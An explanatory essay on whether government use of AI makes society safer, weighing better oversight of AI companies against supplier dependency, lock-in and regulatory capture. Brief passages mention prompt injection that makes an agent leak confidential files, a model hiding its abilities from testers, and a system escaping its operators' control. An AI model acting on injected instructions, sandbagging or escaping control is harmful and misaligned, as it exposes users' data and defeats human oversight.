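# Does Government Use of AI Make Society Safer? Better Oversight Against Dependency and Lock-in

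## How governments use AI and what is in dispute

Public-sector adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI by government bodies, including ministries, regulators, tax and benefits offices, police forces, intelligence services and militaries. Uses range from chatbots that help officials draft letters to systems that select tax returns for further review. Some of these uses predate ChatGPT, but agencies now also buy access to general-purpose models from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models.

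People disagree about whether government use of AI makes society safer. Some argue that only a government that uses AI can oversee AI companies and an economy that increasingly relies on their products. Others argue that a government that relies on AI finds it harder to stop depending on its suppliers and becomes somewhat less willing to restrict the technology. Someone can accept much of both views. For example, Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government should adopt AI sooner, but concedes that growing reliance on it may weaken oversight of the companies that make it.

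### From assistant to decision-maker

In the shallowest form of adoption, an official asks an AI assistant a question and decides what to do with the answer. The US Army's "Staff Sgt. Star", described in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, is a chatbot that draws on approved Army procedures to tell recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. If it became unavailable, recruiters would presumably go back to the manuals and their senior colleagues.

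Automating a process goes further, because the system carries out steps that staff used to do, and people see the result or the exceptions. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon is piloting AI agents (systems that take a series of actions in software without step-by-step direction) for parts of its "authority to operate" procedure, the approval that software needs before the department can run it. This kind of automation is harder to supervise. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from one training course and found that compliance units step in at set events, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and generally stay away once they have given approval. So small a sample is weak evidence of how common this arrangement is, but wherever it exists, it doesn't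 provide the constant supervision that an agent acting all day needs.

A government delegates a decision to an AI system when the system's output determines what happens to a person or firm, or does so in practice because nobody checks it. Tax audit selection can work this way. A model scores the returns, the highest-scoring ones go to auditors, and a shopkeeper may face months of questions as a result. US federal rules contain a rough test for such cases. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), they class a use of AI as "high-impact" when its output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The 2024 wording was broader and covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes.

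The line between AI that informs a decision and AI that effectively makes it is unclear. Among the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their high-risk label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output did not form the principal basis for a decision. Two offices of the Department of Homeland Security read this test differently. The immigration enforcement agency left systems of this sort out of the high-impact class, while the border agency included them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, also blurs the line. An official who must confirm every recommendation may end up confirming all of them, and the agency has then delegated the decision without choosing to.

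AI companies set their own usage limits, which are conditions on what a customer may do with their models. OpenAI states that its Pentagon contracts rule out "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### How much AI governments use

The fullest count comes from the United States, where the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes an annual inventory of federal AI. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 use cases, 445 of them high-impact (12.3%). The growth rate depends on which 2024 count is used. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% from 1,757, with 56 agencies submitting. Brookings gives 69% and 41 agencies, which fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use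 Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). The Brookings author told FedScoop, a trade outlet, that the rise probably reflects both better reporting and new uses, as well as a jump in NASA's list.

The number of use cases is a poor measure of AI's importance in government, since a small trial and a system that affects millions of people each count as one. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the listed uses, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Five large agencies account for more than half of all entries. Large agencies (over 15,000 staff) listed 211 uses on average, while small ones (under 1,000) listed five. Health and Human Services, NASA and Veterans Affairs listed the most.

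The inventory omits the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies, which are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also excuses agencies from listing every use of AI inside off-the-shelf commercial software, though they must certify that such uses exist and list any that are high-impact. The inventory therefore probably misses much everyday use of assistants but covers delegated decisions better. Even for those decisions the record is incomplete, since more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of the information on risk controls that OMB requires. The most telling figure for the argument about dependency is that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies disclosed the origin.

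The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is the largest single case on record here. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that it opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, after the department had awarded OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By late September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and about 500,000 did so nearly every day, a senior official said in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*. A day after that figure was given, the Pentagon's AI chief gave a different figure of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Before the platform opened, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. Staff have built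 some 100,000 agents on it, and the department plans to extend it to secret and top-secret networks. Most of the work appears to be routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

AI use in the British government is also widespread but shallow. Dunton's *People Survey 2025* (2026) reports that 27% of officials said AI saves them at least an hour a week, in a Civil Service survey that drew 343,961 responses. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* describes a trade union survey of more than 2,000 civil service managers, in which nearly two in three had used AI, nine in ten of them only for basic administrative tasks. The National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* had earlier found that 37% of the public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department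 Now Uses AI* (2026) reports that all 30 departments now use it, but this figure deserves some caution because the article does not name who ran the survey and the only person it quotes works in public relations.

The European Union has no count like the American one. The European Commission has a database of over 1,600 public-sector AI uses, and its Joint Research Centre (2026) tracks more than 200 cases of generative AI, but these are collected examples and are a poor guide to totals.

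Tax offices are ahead of most of government in using AI. OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025) reports that 9% of tax administrations used AI in 2016 and 69% in 2023, with another 24% implementing it. The International Growth Centre, a research body, cites 48.5% from a different OECD dataset, so the rise is more certain than the exact share. Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that 79% of OECD members that use AI in taxation use it for enforcement and compliance. Greece, for example, compares satellite pictures to find undeclared buildings and swimming pools. In a survey about AI assistants, only 22% of staff at Britain's tax authority reported saving an hour a week, among the lowest shares of any major department, but such surveys may miss the kind of AI that matters most in a tax office.

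### Oversight, dependency and lock-in in one tax agency

Suppose a tax agency receives ten million returns a year and can audit 20,000. It buys a model that a private firm has trained on past audits, uses it to score every return, and audits the 20,000 with the highest scores. If the scores improve targeting, the agency collects more revenue and audits fewer honest taxpayers.

Oversight of AI companies, one of two kinds of oversight at issue here, is a government's ability to see, test and correct what AI developers do. The agency has a little of this ability as a customer, because it can run the model on old cases whose outcomes it knows, ask for documentation and insist on repairs. But none of that shows the agency what the firm is building in its laboratory, or how safely it is doing so.

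Oversight of government is the ability of courts, legislatures, auditors and the public to see and correct what government does. A taxpayer may want to know why the agency picked her, or a state auditor may suspect that the model tends to pick small traders because they rarely fight back. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) uses the word "scrutability" for what they need, which is that outsiders can follow the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. An agency might win full access to the firm's model on condition that it keeps the details confidential. That would improve its oversight of the company without helping the taxpayer understand the agency's decision. AI assistants can also affect oversight of government. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) says that Pentagon staff use GenAI.mil to write reports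 to Congress, which are one of the ways Congress oversees the Pentagon.

Supplier dependency is reliance on one firm's AI for a function that would stop or get worse if the firm withdrew or the government removed it. For example, if a tax agency uses a firm's AI to select audits, audit selection would suffer if the firm went bankrupt or tightened its usage limits to exclude tax enforcement. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on public-sector AI for *Fault Lines* (2026). One described a milder form of dependency, in which British councils are "at the mercy of vendors" when they need a feature changed. The study puts Microsoft's public contracts since 2018 at over £1 billion, nearly three times those of the next supplier.

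Technology dependency is reliance on AI itself, whoever supplies it. If the tax agency signed with three firms, any of which could take over within a week, it would mostly end its supplier dependency. But it would still depend on AI if the officials who once chose audits by hand had retired and nobody had learned to do it since. If researchers then found a flaw common to all such models, or parliament wanted to suspend their use, the agency could not do its job. The Pentagon reduced its exposure to Google when it added ChatGPT and Grok to Gemini, but it may well have increased its reliance on chatbots.

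A switching cost is the money, time and lost performance involved in changing supplier. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a user with a supplier or technology it would otherwise leave. In a hypothetical case, a rival offers the tax agency an equally good model for £3 million a year less, saving £15 million over a five-year contract. Moving would require £6 million for new software connections and retraining, and the agency would lose £12 million in audit revenue while the new model adjusts to its data. The switching cost of £18 million exceeds the saving, so the agency stays with a supplier it would rather leave. If the switching cost were £10 million, the agency would move, and there would be no lock-in. It would still have had a supplier dependency before the move, because an orderly move takes a year and the supplier could have withdrawn overnight.

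GenAI.mil drew complaints about lock-in early. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* quotes an anonymous defence official who described it as "stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". The official spoke when Gemini was the only frontier model on offer, and this single complaint does not measure what leaving would cost.

### The risks and the points of dispute

Government use of AI bears on four kinds of societal risk. Public services can fail, as they did in the Netherlands and Australia, where Brookings says the failures caused serious financial and psychological hardship and, in the Dutch case, contributed to the fall of a government. Dangerous AI can go unregulated because the state lacks the means or the will to restrain its makers. Power can concentrate in AI companies or in the part of government that commands the systems. People can also lose control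 of AI itself, for example if automated military processes escalate a conflict or a system escapes its operators' control. Vaintrob discusses all four, treating some as reasons for governments to adopt AI and others as reasons for caution. A single purchase can affect these risks differently. A testing laboratory that uses AI to examine new models may lower the risk of dangerous AI going unregulated, while a benefits office that hands its decisions to a cheap classifier raises the risk of failed services without improving regulation.

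Much therefore depends on whether AI improves oversight, and of whom. Those who favour adoption expect it to raise a government's capacity to regulate, meaning the skill, staff, information and tools needed to make and enforce rules. This is plausible when a regulator uses AI to monitor compliance, but it is much less clear that the government learns how to inspect Google when a million soldiers use Gemini to draft memos.

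People also disagree about how hard it is to leave a supplier. If agencies can swap one model for another in weeks, supplier dependency is much less of a worry, though technology dependency remains. The question became practical in 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to receive that label.

A government that cannot do without AI may also be unwilling to restrict it, even when officials and legislators have the capacity to enforce the rules they impose. On 23 September 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief called GenAI.mil "a huge win" and, at the same event, rejected calls to slow AI development, MeriTalk reports. It is hard to tell whether his support for the platform led him to oppose a slowdown, because he gave competition with China as his reason and might have said the same without the platform.

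A government can grow more capable while its overseers fall behind, so who gains power is a separate question. Vaintrob warns that the parts of government that adopt AI first may take on more and more responsibility without anyone intending it. Caputo is more hopeful because courts and legislatures could use the same technology to search records too large for their staff. That would require them to get the tools and agencies to keep searchable records.

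The answers to these questions may depend on when governments adopt AI and on what contract terms. Vaintrob argues that a government that waits will adopt AI in a rush after a crisis, with less time for testing and less bargaining power over a more concentrated industry. A counterargument is that early adoption gives dependency longer to set in. The contract may also matter a great deal. Instead of signing the standard terms, the tax agency could keep a few officials choosing audits by hand, own the training data and hold the right to show a court how the model works.

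## The case that governments need AI to oversee AI

Vaintrob argues that the government should adopt AI because companies are taking it up faster and the gap is growing. If the government falls far enough behind, she argues, it will no longer be able to check what AI companies tell it or respond quickly enough when something goes wrong. Power would then pass to the companies, or to the few agencies that did adopt AI. She wrote in April 2025 about the US federal government, mostly its civilian side, and some of the evidence has changed since.

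### Is government falling further behind?

For the first step, Vaintrob relies partly on job listings and surveys. AI roles made up about 2% of private-sector listings in 2023 and about 0.25% of public-sector ones, but listings show who is hiring specialists rather than who uses AI. The surveys are hard to compare because one asked about organisations and the other about individuals. Late in 2024, 12% of 839 IT decision-makers in government, education, healthcare and non-profits told Amazon Web Services that their organisation had adopted generative AI. A national survey found that over 28% of adults used it for work. Some staff may use ChatGPT on their own initiative in organisations that haven't adopted it.

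Her explanation of why governments are slow is more convincing. Agencies lack technical staff, run old computer systems and buy slowly, and an official who tries something new gets little credit if it works. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, gives much the same diagnosis. It cites, for example, a rule that makes the Pentagon class each expense as research, procurement or maintenance. A software supplier does all three at once, so the rule can delay a purchase for months or prevent it.

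Adoption has sped up since Vaintrob wrote. Two days after her article appeared, the White House issued a memorandum, cited by Caputo, that told agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI". The rapid take-up of GenAI.mil shows that a department can quickly close a gap in everyday chatbot use if its leaders want to. But the civilian agencies that list the most AI uses deal with health, space and veterans, and have little to do with supervising AI companies.

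The second step, that the gap compounds, rests partly on the profits and skills a firm gains from using AI well, which make its next system easier to adopt. Vaintrob also argues that a fixed delay does more harm when AI improves at an accelerating rate. Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year and the government runs a year behind. If companies have systems rated 2 today and the government has systems rated 1, in four years the ratings will be 32 and 16. The difference will have grown from 1 to 16, but the companies' systems will still be twice as capable. Oversight will be much harder if what an inspector misses grows with the difference, but no harder if she can manage with tools half as good as the company's.

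AI agents could lengthen the delay, which would widen the gap on either measure. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that make an agent send out confidential files, so agencies have good reason to be slow in giving agents access to their systems. The America First Policy Institute cites a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, that such worries "hinder adoption today". Pentagon staff have nonetheless built many agents, so the delay varies a lot between departments. Vaintrob accepts that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled, if the government took more direct control of AI development, or if adoption became a top national priority, which has partly happened.

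### What a government without AI could not do

Suppose a company announces that it tested whether its new model could help with biological weapons and found no danger. An official without testing tools cannot repeat the tests, so she has to take the company's word. Vaintrob adds that companies and their AI systems might begin to do important things that regulators neither understand nor supervise. She compares this to finance before the 2008 crisis, when regulators' monitoring did not keep up with increasingly complex financial products.

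She lists several agencies where AI could help. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces US export controls, including those on advanced chips. AI there would monitor compliance automatically and forecast supply chain disruptions. For example, it might compare licences with shipping records and company registers, and flag a new distributor that orders far more chips than its known customers could use. An investigator would still have to find out where the chips went, but the AI would search more records than the bureau's staff could read.

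At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, AI would help test new AI systems quickly. A testing tool could write thousands of dangerous requests, send them to a new model in many wordings and grade the answers. Officials would still have to choose which dangers to look for and decide how much risk is acceptable. They would also need access to the model, preferably before its release, and no tool can get them that access if the company refuses.

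The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, would use AI to scan trading for early signs of manipulation and direct its enforcement staff to the cases where they could recover the most illegal profit. This matters more as AI systems do more of the trading, because a scheme could start and finish before a person noticed it.

Of these examples, only NIST's work directly examines what AI companies build. Export-control monitoring tracks who gets the hardware, and market surveillance covers an economy where AI is one of many sources of trouble. Each would also need a tool made for a particular regulator, and none depends on officials elsewhere using chatbots.

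Vaintrob ends her argument by describing how power might shift. Groups that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying, and AI can make that lobbying more effective. An agency with no one who can compare AI products depends on what sellers tell it. Officials may also come to rely on a system that somebody has subtly shaped to favour a particular agenda. By her figures, the Defense Department accounts for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so if civilian agencies make no progress with AI, the department is the obvious candidate to take on work they can no longer handle.

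This step may underrate the powers that governments already have. A state can demand documents, impose fines and ban products. It can also put the burden of proof on AI companies, as drug regulators do when they refuse to approve a medicine until the manufacturer has shown that it works. The government would then not have to discover every danger itself. But it would still need people who can judge a company's evidence, and a regulator without them will either approve too much or block everything.

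### Making government easier to oversee

Caputo begins with a different problem, which he calls the "capability-accountability trap". A new technology creates problems that only experts can handle, so the government hires experts, but their decisions are then too technical for judges, legislators and voters to check. For example, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 because legislatures and courts could not work out fair railway rates. The commissioners were better at it, but judges could not easily tell whether the commissioners' rates were right.

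Courts dealt with this by checking whether an agency had held hearings, kept a record and given reasons. They mostly left the substance of the decision alone. While the Supreme Court was considering a pollution case in the 1980s, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Over time, procedures piled up and became a burden. In Caputo's example, the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, the limit on fine soot in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and its introduction to the rule, which was supposed to be "concise", ran to 200 pages. Much of this material protects agencies against lawsuits and does little to help an ordinary reader understand the decision.

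The Supreme Court has recently tried another solution, moving power to institutions it finds easier to understand. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, reasoning that voters would then know whom to blame. Caputo agrees with the Court that accountability has eroded, but he thinks its remedy makes government less capable. The questions that judges take over are still technical, and judges usually know less about them than the agencies did.

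Caputo thinks AI could help because it may make a decision easier to understand without making the decision itself simpler. A congressional aide could ask an AI system which assumptions drive an agency's cost estimate and how the estimate would change if the agency gave less weight to future harms. At present, she might spend weeks on the record or wait for a lobbyist to complain. A person whose disability claim is denied could learn what evidence was missing instead of getting a form letter. Caputo expects the largest gains where officials apply settled criteria to many similar cases. He expects smaller gains where the science is disputed, and he does not want AI to settle questions of value, such as how many jobs cleaner air is worth.

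Agencies' own AI systems could become just as hard to understand as their experts, so he proposes three legal devices to keep them open to checking. Suppose an agency uses a private firm's AI to recommend decisions on disability claims. It would have to keep a Model and System Dossier, which is a file that becomes part of the official record a court can examine. The dossier would state:

- what the system is for and whether an official reviews each recommendation
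- where the training data came from
- how often the system makes mistakes, including for different groups of claimants
- what weaknesses testers found and how the agency monitors the system in use
- what changed between versions, and which official is responsible
- what the supplier refuses to disclose, and why

The material-model-change trigger governs updates. Suppose the firm updates the model and the share of claims it recommends approving drops from 40% to 33%. If the agency had set a threshold of five percentage points in advance, this change would count as material, and the agency would have to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effects. A change in the system's reasoning could also count. If the model starts to rely on medical evidence instead of work history, claimants need to send different documents, even if the approval rate stays the same. When an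 update effectively changes the standard claimants must meet, Caputo would treat it as an amendment to the rule and require the usual amendment procedure. Minor updates would need only an entry in the change log.

Under deference to audit, a judge reading the dossier would ask whether the agency had documented, tested and monitored the system as the law requires, and whether independent auditors had verified this. If so, she would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. She would not assess the model herself, or trust the agency merely because it employs experts. A claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias that the auditors missed. The auditors would come from the agency itself, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. CAISI could help set the standards, and a central office would examine the systems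 with the greatest effects on people.

Caputo says his proposal would fail unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what it covers. Suppose auditing ten systems costs $10 million. If auditing a hundred comparable systems costs $100 million, the dossier only adds paperwork. If it costs $30 million because auditors can reuse and automate their tests, the proposal meets his condition. He expects it to do so because checking an answer generally takes less work than producing one, but he has no cost data. Frontier models also change often, and frequent material changes could use up much of the saving.

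Agencies might also fill in the dossier without learning anything from it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, warns that compliance can turn into "symbolic documentation" when an organisation lacks the capacity to act on what it writes down. US agencies already struggle with lighter duties, as the gaps in their records on high-impact uses show. Making the dossier enforceable in court might help, but it could also bring back the defensive paperwork that Caputo wants to reduce.

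His framework mostly improves oversight of government rather than of AI companies. A dossier can force a company to disclose some information about a product it sells to an agency, but it does not cover models that the company keeps in its laboratory. He also concedes that AI cannot make Congress supervise agencies if its members do not want to.

### A state neither too weak nor too strong

More government capability does not always make society safer. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong. They describe three kinds of state: the despotic Leviathan, which dominates society; the absent Leviathan, which can barely govern; and the shackled Leviathan, which is powerful but under society's control. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) goes through their examples,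 in which China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 became despotic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has had an absent state for most of its history, and Britain and the United States are shackled.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They warn that a government with AGI could watch and control its population far more closely than any past state. But if AGI spread quickly among companies and private groups while the government stayed as it was, the state might lose the ability to govern them. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, a short account of the paper, Bullock writes that a government that adopts the technology too slowly lets bad actors "run circles" around it, while one that moves too fast with too few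 safeguards invites AI surveillance.

This gives some support to both Vaintrob and Caputo. In the corridor, state and society have to grow stronger together, so a more capable government needs more capable courts, legislatures and citizens. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and rules that regulators can adapt. This advice is too general to establish how close a particular country is to either edge. A government can also be too weak in one area and too strong in another. It might be unable to test a frontier model but very good at tracking its critics, and buying more AI for its police would not fix that weakness. The same software that links travel, tax and phone records could be used to find chip smugglers or protest organisers.

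### Competence or willingness

Governments may fail to regulate AI because they do not want to, and better tools would not help with that. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a detailed bill that required safety measures from the developers of the most expensive AI models, but the governor vetoed it. Government use of AI could make such outcomes more likely if officials who rely on AI become reluctant to restrict it.

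Vaintrob accepts that polarisation, selfish choices and poor judgement could make a government respond badly however much AI it uses. But she argues that good regulation needs competence as well as willingness, and that the US is not on course to have the competence. A law that requires companies to test their models achieves little if no official can tell whether they have done it properly. She thinks that without AI of its own, the government would regulate ineffectively or leave the work to private actors, including the AI companies.

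She is right that a government needs both, but that doesn't mean a lack of competence is what limits regulation now. Better enforcement tools don't help where a legislature has passed no rules. Her reply is stronger about the future, because agencies take years to hire staff and rebuild their systems. A government that starts this work only once it is willing to regulate may not be able to regulate in time.

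Competence and willingness can also affect each other. Many opponents of AI regulation argue that the government would do it badly, and an agency with a record of sound testing would weaken that argument. But public trust in government changes slowly, so a good record would take a long time to help pass a law. Willingness probably increases competence faster, because a legislature that wants strict rules can also vote for the money to enforce them.

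*Between Niti and Nyaya (2026)* offers some evidence from interviews about AI governance in US states. Lack of capacity was a recurring explanation for slow progress. One participant said that some commitments had to wait because they would have required "too much effort and human capacity" from the people carrying them out. But officials explaining their own inaction have a reason to blame a lack of staff rather than a lack of interest, and the study discusses a rival view that such governance is largely symbolic or shaped by vendors. It also points to a lack of legal authority as a separate obstacle. States started with publicly visible measures that the executive could adopt quickly, while enforceable rights for people harmed by AI needed new definitions and statutes. AI could help draft a statute, but it cannot give an agency powers that the legislature has withheld.

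### Does a regulator need wide adoption or only skilled staff?

The capacity these interviews describe comes mostly from people. The America First Policy Institute likewise treats hiring experts and adopting AI as separate problems with separate remedies. Its main example of government failure is that nobody prepared for AI's growing demand for electricity. Preventing that failure would have required little AI, since the institute says a small team of informed analysts could have foreseen the demand.

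Such people are expensive. According to the America First Policy Institute, the top salary is $195,200 on the ordinary federal pay scale and $250,600 on the executive one, while the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns over $500,000. Pay may not be the whole problem, though. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that plans to place 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The institute suggests a reserve of experts who would work for the government up to 130 days a year and keep their private-sector jobs. That would bring in skills cheaply, but an engineer who still works for an AI company is a poor choice to inspect it or its rivals.

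Other work on regulation suggests that governments need specialised capacity. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) calls for staff who can buy AI competently and test it before use, lasting funding, and coordination between regulators whose responsibilities overlap. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) predicts that effective regulation will depend on documentation, evaluation standards, duties to report incidents, and reviews that start when a model reaches a given level of risk or capability. A government could do all of this with a few hundred well-equipped specialists, even if most of its officials never used a chatbot.

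Vaintrob's recommendations are closer to this case than her general argument suggests. She rejects the choice between speeding up and slowing down AI adoption across the whole government, and warns that loud calls for adoption may lead agencies to buy weak tools. She wants agencies such as NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security to adopt AI early, and wants the government to build its own capacity to test models, with technical staff, computing power and practice on companies' earlier models. She would also separate the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it.

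Governments still have some reasons to use AI beyond a few specialist offices. AI will affect agencies that have nothing to do with regulating it. Caputo notes that AI-generated comments are already flooding public consultations, and a benefits office could face a similar flood of false claims. Staff who read every submission by hand would fall behind, and a testing team at NIST could not do the reading for them. Specialised tools also need usable data. Vaintrob describes a planned AI tool for navigating one federal agency's main portal. Staff would first have had to map and describe every database by hand, which might have taken several years. This supports modernising records across government, though it does not require every official to have an AI assistant.

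Officials' everyday use of AI is a weaker reason for governments to adopt it. Officials may well learn that AI makes things up or agrees too readily with its user, but in ordinary office work they never need to find out whether a new model can help build a weapon or hide its abilities from testers.

Overseeing AI companies therefore seems to require deep adoption in a few places, while coping with AI's effects on the economy requires more adoption in enforcement and claims work. Courts, auditors and congressional staff would be the most useful adopters for overseeing government. But even a small programme would create some dependency. If CAISI uses one company's model to write and grade its tests, it needs that company's cooperation to do its job, and it may have to examine the same company's next model.

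## The case that reliance makes governments less willing to restrict AI

When Vaintrob's article appeared in April 2025, Michael Dickens, a critic of rapid AI development, replied in an online comment that government reliance on AI could make regulation less likely. He thought governments lacked the will to regulate AI more than the competence. If policymakers came to depend on AI systems, he argued, restricting AI would hurt them, so they would become even less willing to do it.

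### From reliance to weaker rules

He objects that once agencies rely on AI, restricting it harms the agencies themselves, so officials resist restrictions and rules become rarer or weaker.

The first step depends on how well an agency could do the work by other means, not only on how widely it uses AI. An official who loses the chatbot that drafts her memos will write them more slowly, and few people outside her office will notice. But a tax agency whose staff can no longer choose audits by hand would start to lose revenue immediately if it lost its AI system.

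The second step depends on the type of restriction. Suppose the tax agency's audits bring in £400 million a year with AI and would bring in £300 million without it. A law that suspended all such models for six months would cost the agency £50 million. A law that required companies to test new frontier models before release would cost it nothing at first, because it could keep using its current model. It might eventually pay more or wait longer for the next version. Another participant in the exchange with Dickens expected governments to use mostly older, well-tested systems, which rules for new models would not affect. That now looks too optimistic, since the Pentagon gives its staff frontier models.

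Reliance may also make officials want some kinds of regulation. An agency that depends on a model has good reason to support security standards and mandatory fault reporting, but much less reason to support a rule that would require the model to be switched off.

The third step requires that the officials who would lose out know it and have some say over the rule. A tax office doesn't write AI law, but ministers may ask for its opinion, and a defence ministry's opinion would carry more weight. Some old evidence suggests that users of a technology can soften the rules on it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found that states with 100 more farm trucks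 per 1,000 agricultural workers tended to have limits about 3,400 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks, after allowing for road quality and the length of rail journeys.

These three factors accounted for half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The causation could also run the other way, since farmers may have bought more trucks where the law let them carry more. Unlike agencies, farmers could vote, although agencies can brief ministers and help draft the rules.

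The last step of the argument holds only if these officials have more influence than everyone who wants the restriction. Dickens himself cites polls in which most of the public supports regulating AI, and a serious accident would probably increase that support. But even if officials couldn't defeat a bill, they could weaken it by asking for a long transition period or an exemption for their own agency.

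The argument therefore seems strongest for emergency measures that suspend systems already in use, and weakest for conditions on new models. Reluctance to suspend a system is still a serious problem, because a government might need to act quickly if researchers found a dangerous flaw in it.

### Fear of loss, bargaining power and expertise

Reliance could make officials reluctant to restrict AI in at least three ways. The simplest is that they fear losing a service, which requires no pressure from the supplier. Dickens argued that if Microsoft Office turned out to be dangerous, governments would be less likely to ban it because so much of their work depends on it. The other participant answered that the US government uses a lot of software without doing much to promote its development, and that a government that uses Office probably understands its faults better. Both could be right, since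 using a product may help officials notice a danger even though depending on it makes it harder to act.

Reliance also gives suppliers bargaining power. A company might threaten to withdraw its model or raise the price if the government passes a rule it dislikes. It may not need to make the threat if officials anticipate it. Vaintrob warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to gain special advantages and evade oversight. In her reply to Dickens, she adds that the US may already make policy concessions to defence firms such as Lockheed Martin because of its relationship with them, though she does not describe a case.

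Cheap introductory offers could increase this power. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each provide their AI tools for $1. The companies presumably hoped for other benefits, such as full-price contracts later. *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (Edwards, 2025) argues that the offers would make agencies adopt AI faster and on a larger scale, and leave the government dependent on a few companies. But Edwards wrote in the month of the announcement, so she was predicting dependency, and her article doesn't show that either company used the deal to influence policy.

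Governments also have bargaining power because, as Dickens pointed out, they make the laws. A supplier that threatened to withdraw would risk losing a customer that can also investigate or punish it. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026 shows that a government may be willing to act against a company whose product it uses.

The third mechanism is reliance on the supplier for expertise, which can lead to regulatory capture. A captured regulator serves the industry it is supposed to regulate rather than the public. People usually trace this idea to Stigler's article, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there.

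Stigler claimed that industries generally acquire regulation and benefit from it. In return, they give political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and help with fundraising. Voters rarely stop them because each voter loses too little to make it worth learning about the issue. For example, he estimated that oil import quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. The cost per person was small, while the oil companies had a great deal to gain.

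Expertise plays little part in this account. Stigler also thought established firms often want rules that keep rivals out, so he did not expect captured regulation to be light. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. A captured AI regulator might impose licensing costs that OpenAI could afford and a new company couldn't, without restricting OpenAI's riskiest research. Dickens expects reliance to lead to fewer or weaker rules, but it could also lead to many rules that do little for safety.

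Stigler's claim does not apply to every regulator. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later lists overclaiming as perhaps the most notable weakness of his article. Stigler himself admitted some exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

Later writers give expertise a larger role. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes a form of capture that works through "intellectual, ideological, or political forms of dominance". According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. Suppose an agency has to write a safety test, nobody on its staff knows how, and it asks the company that supplies its chatbot. The company's engineers recommend, in good faith, the test they know best, and their own model passes it. *A Framework for the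 Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that capture can happen without corruption.

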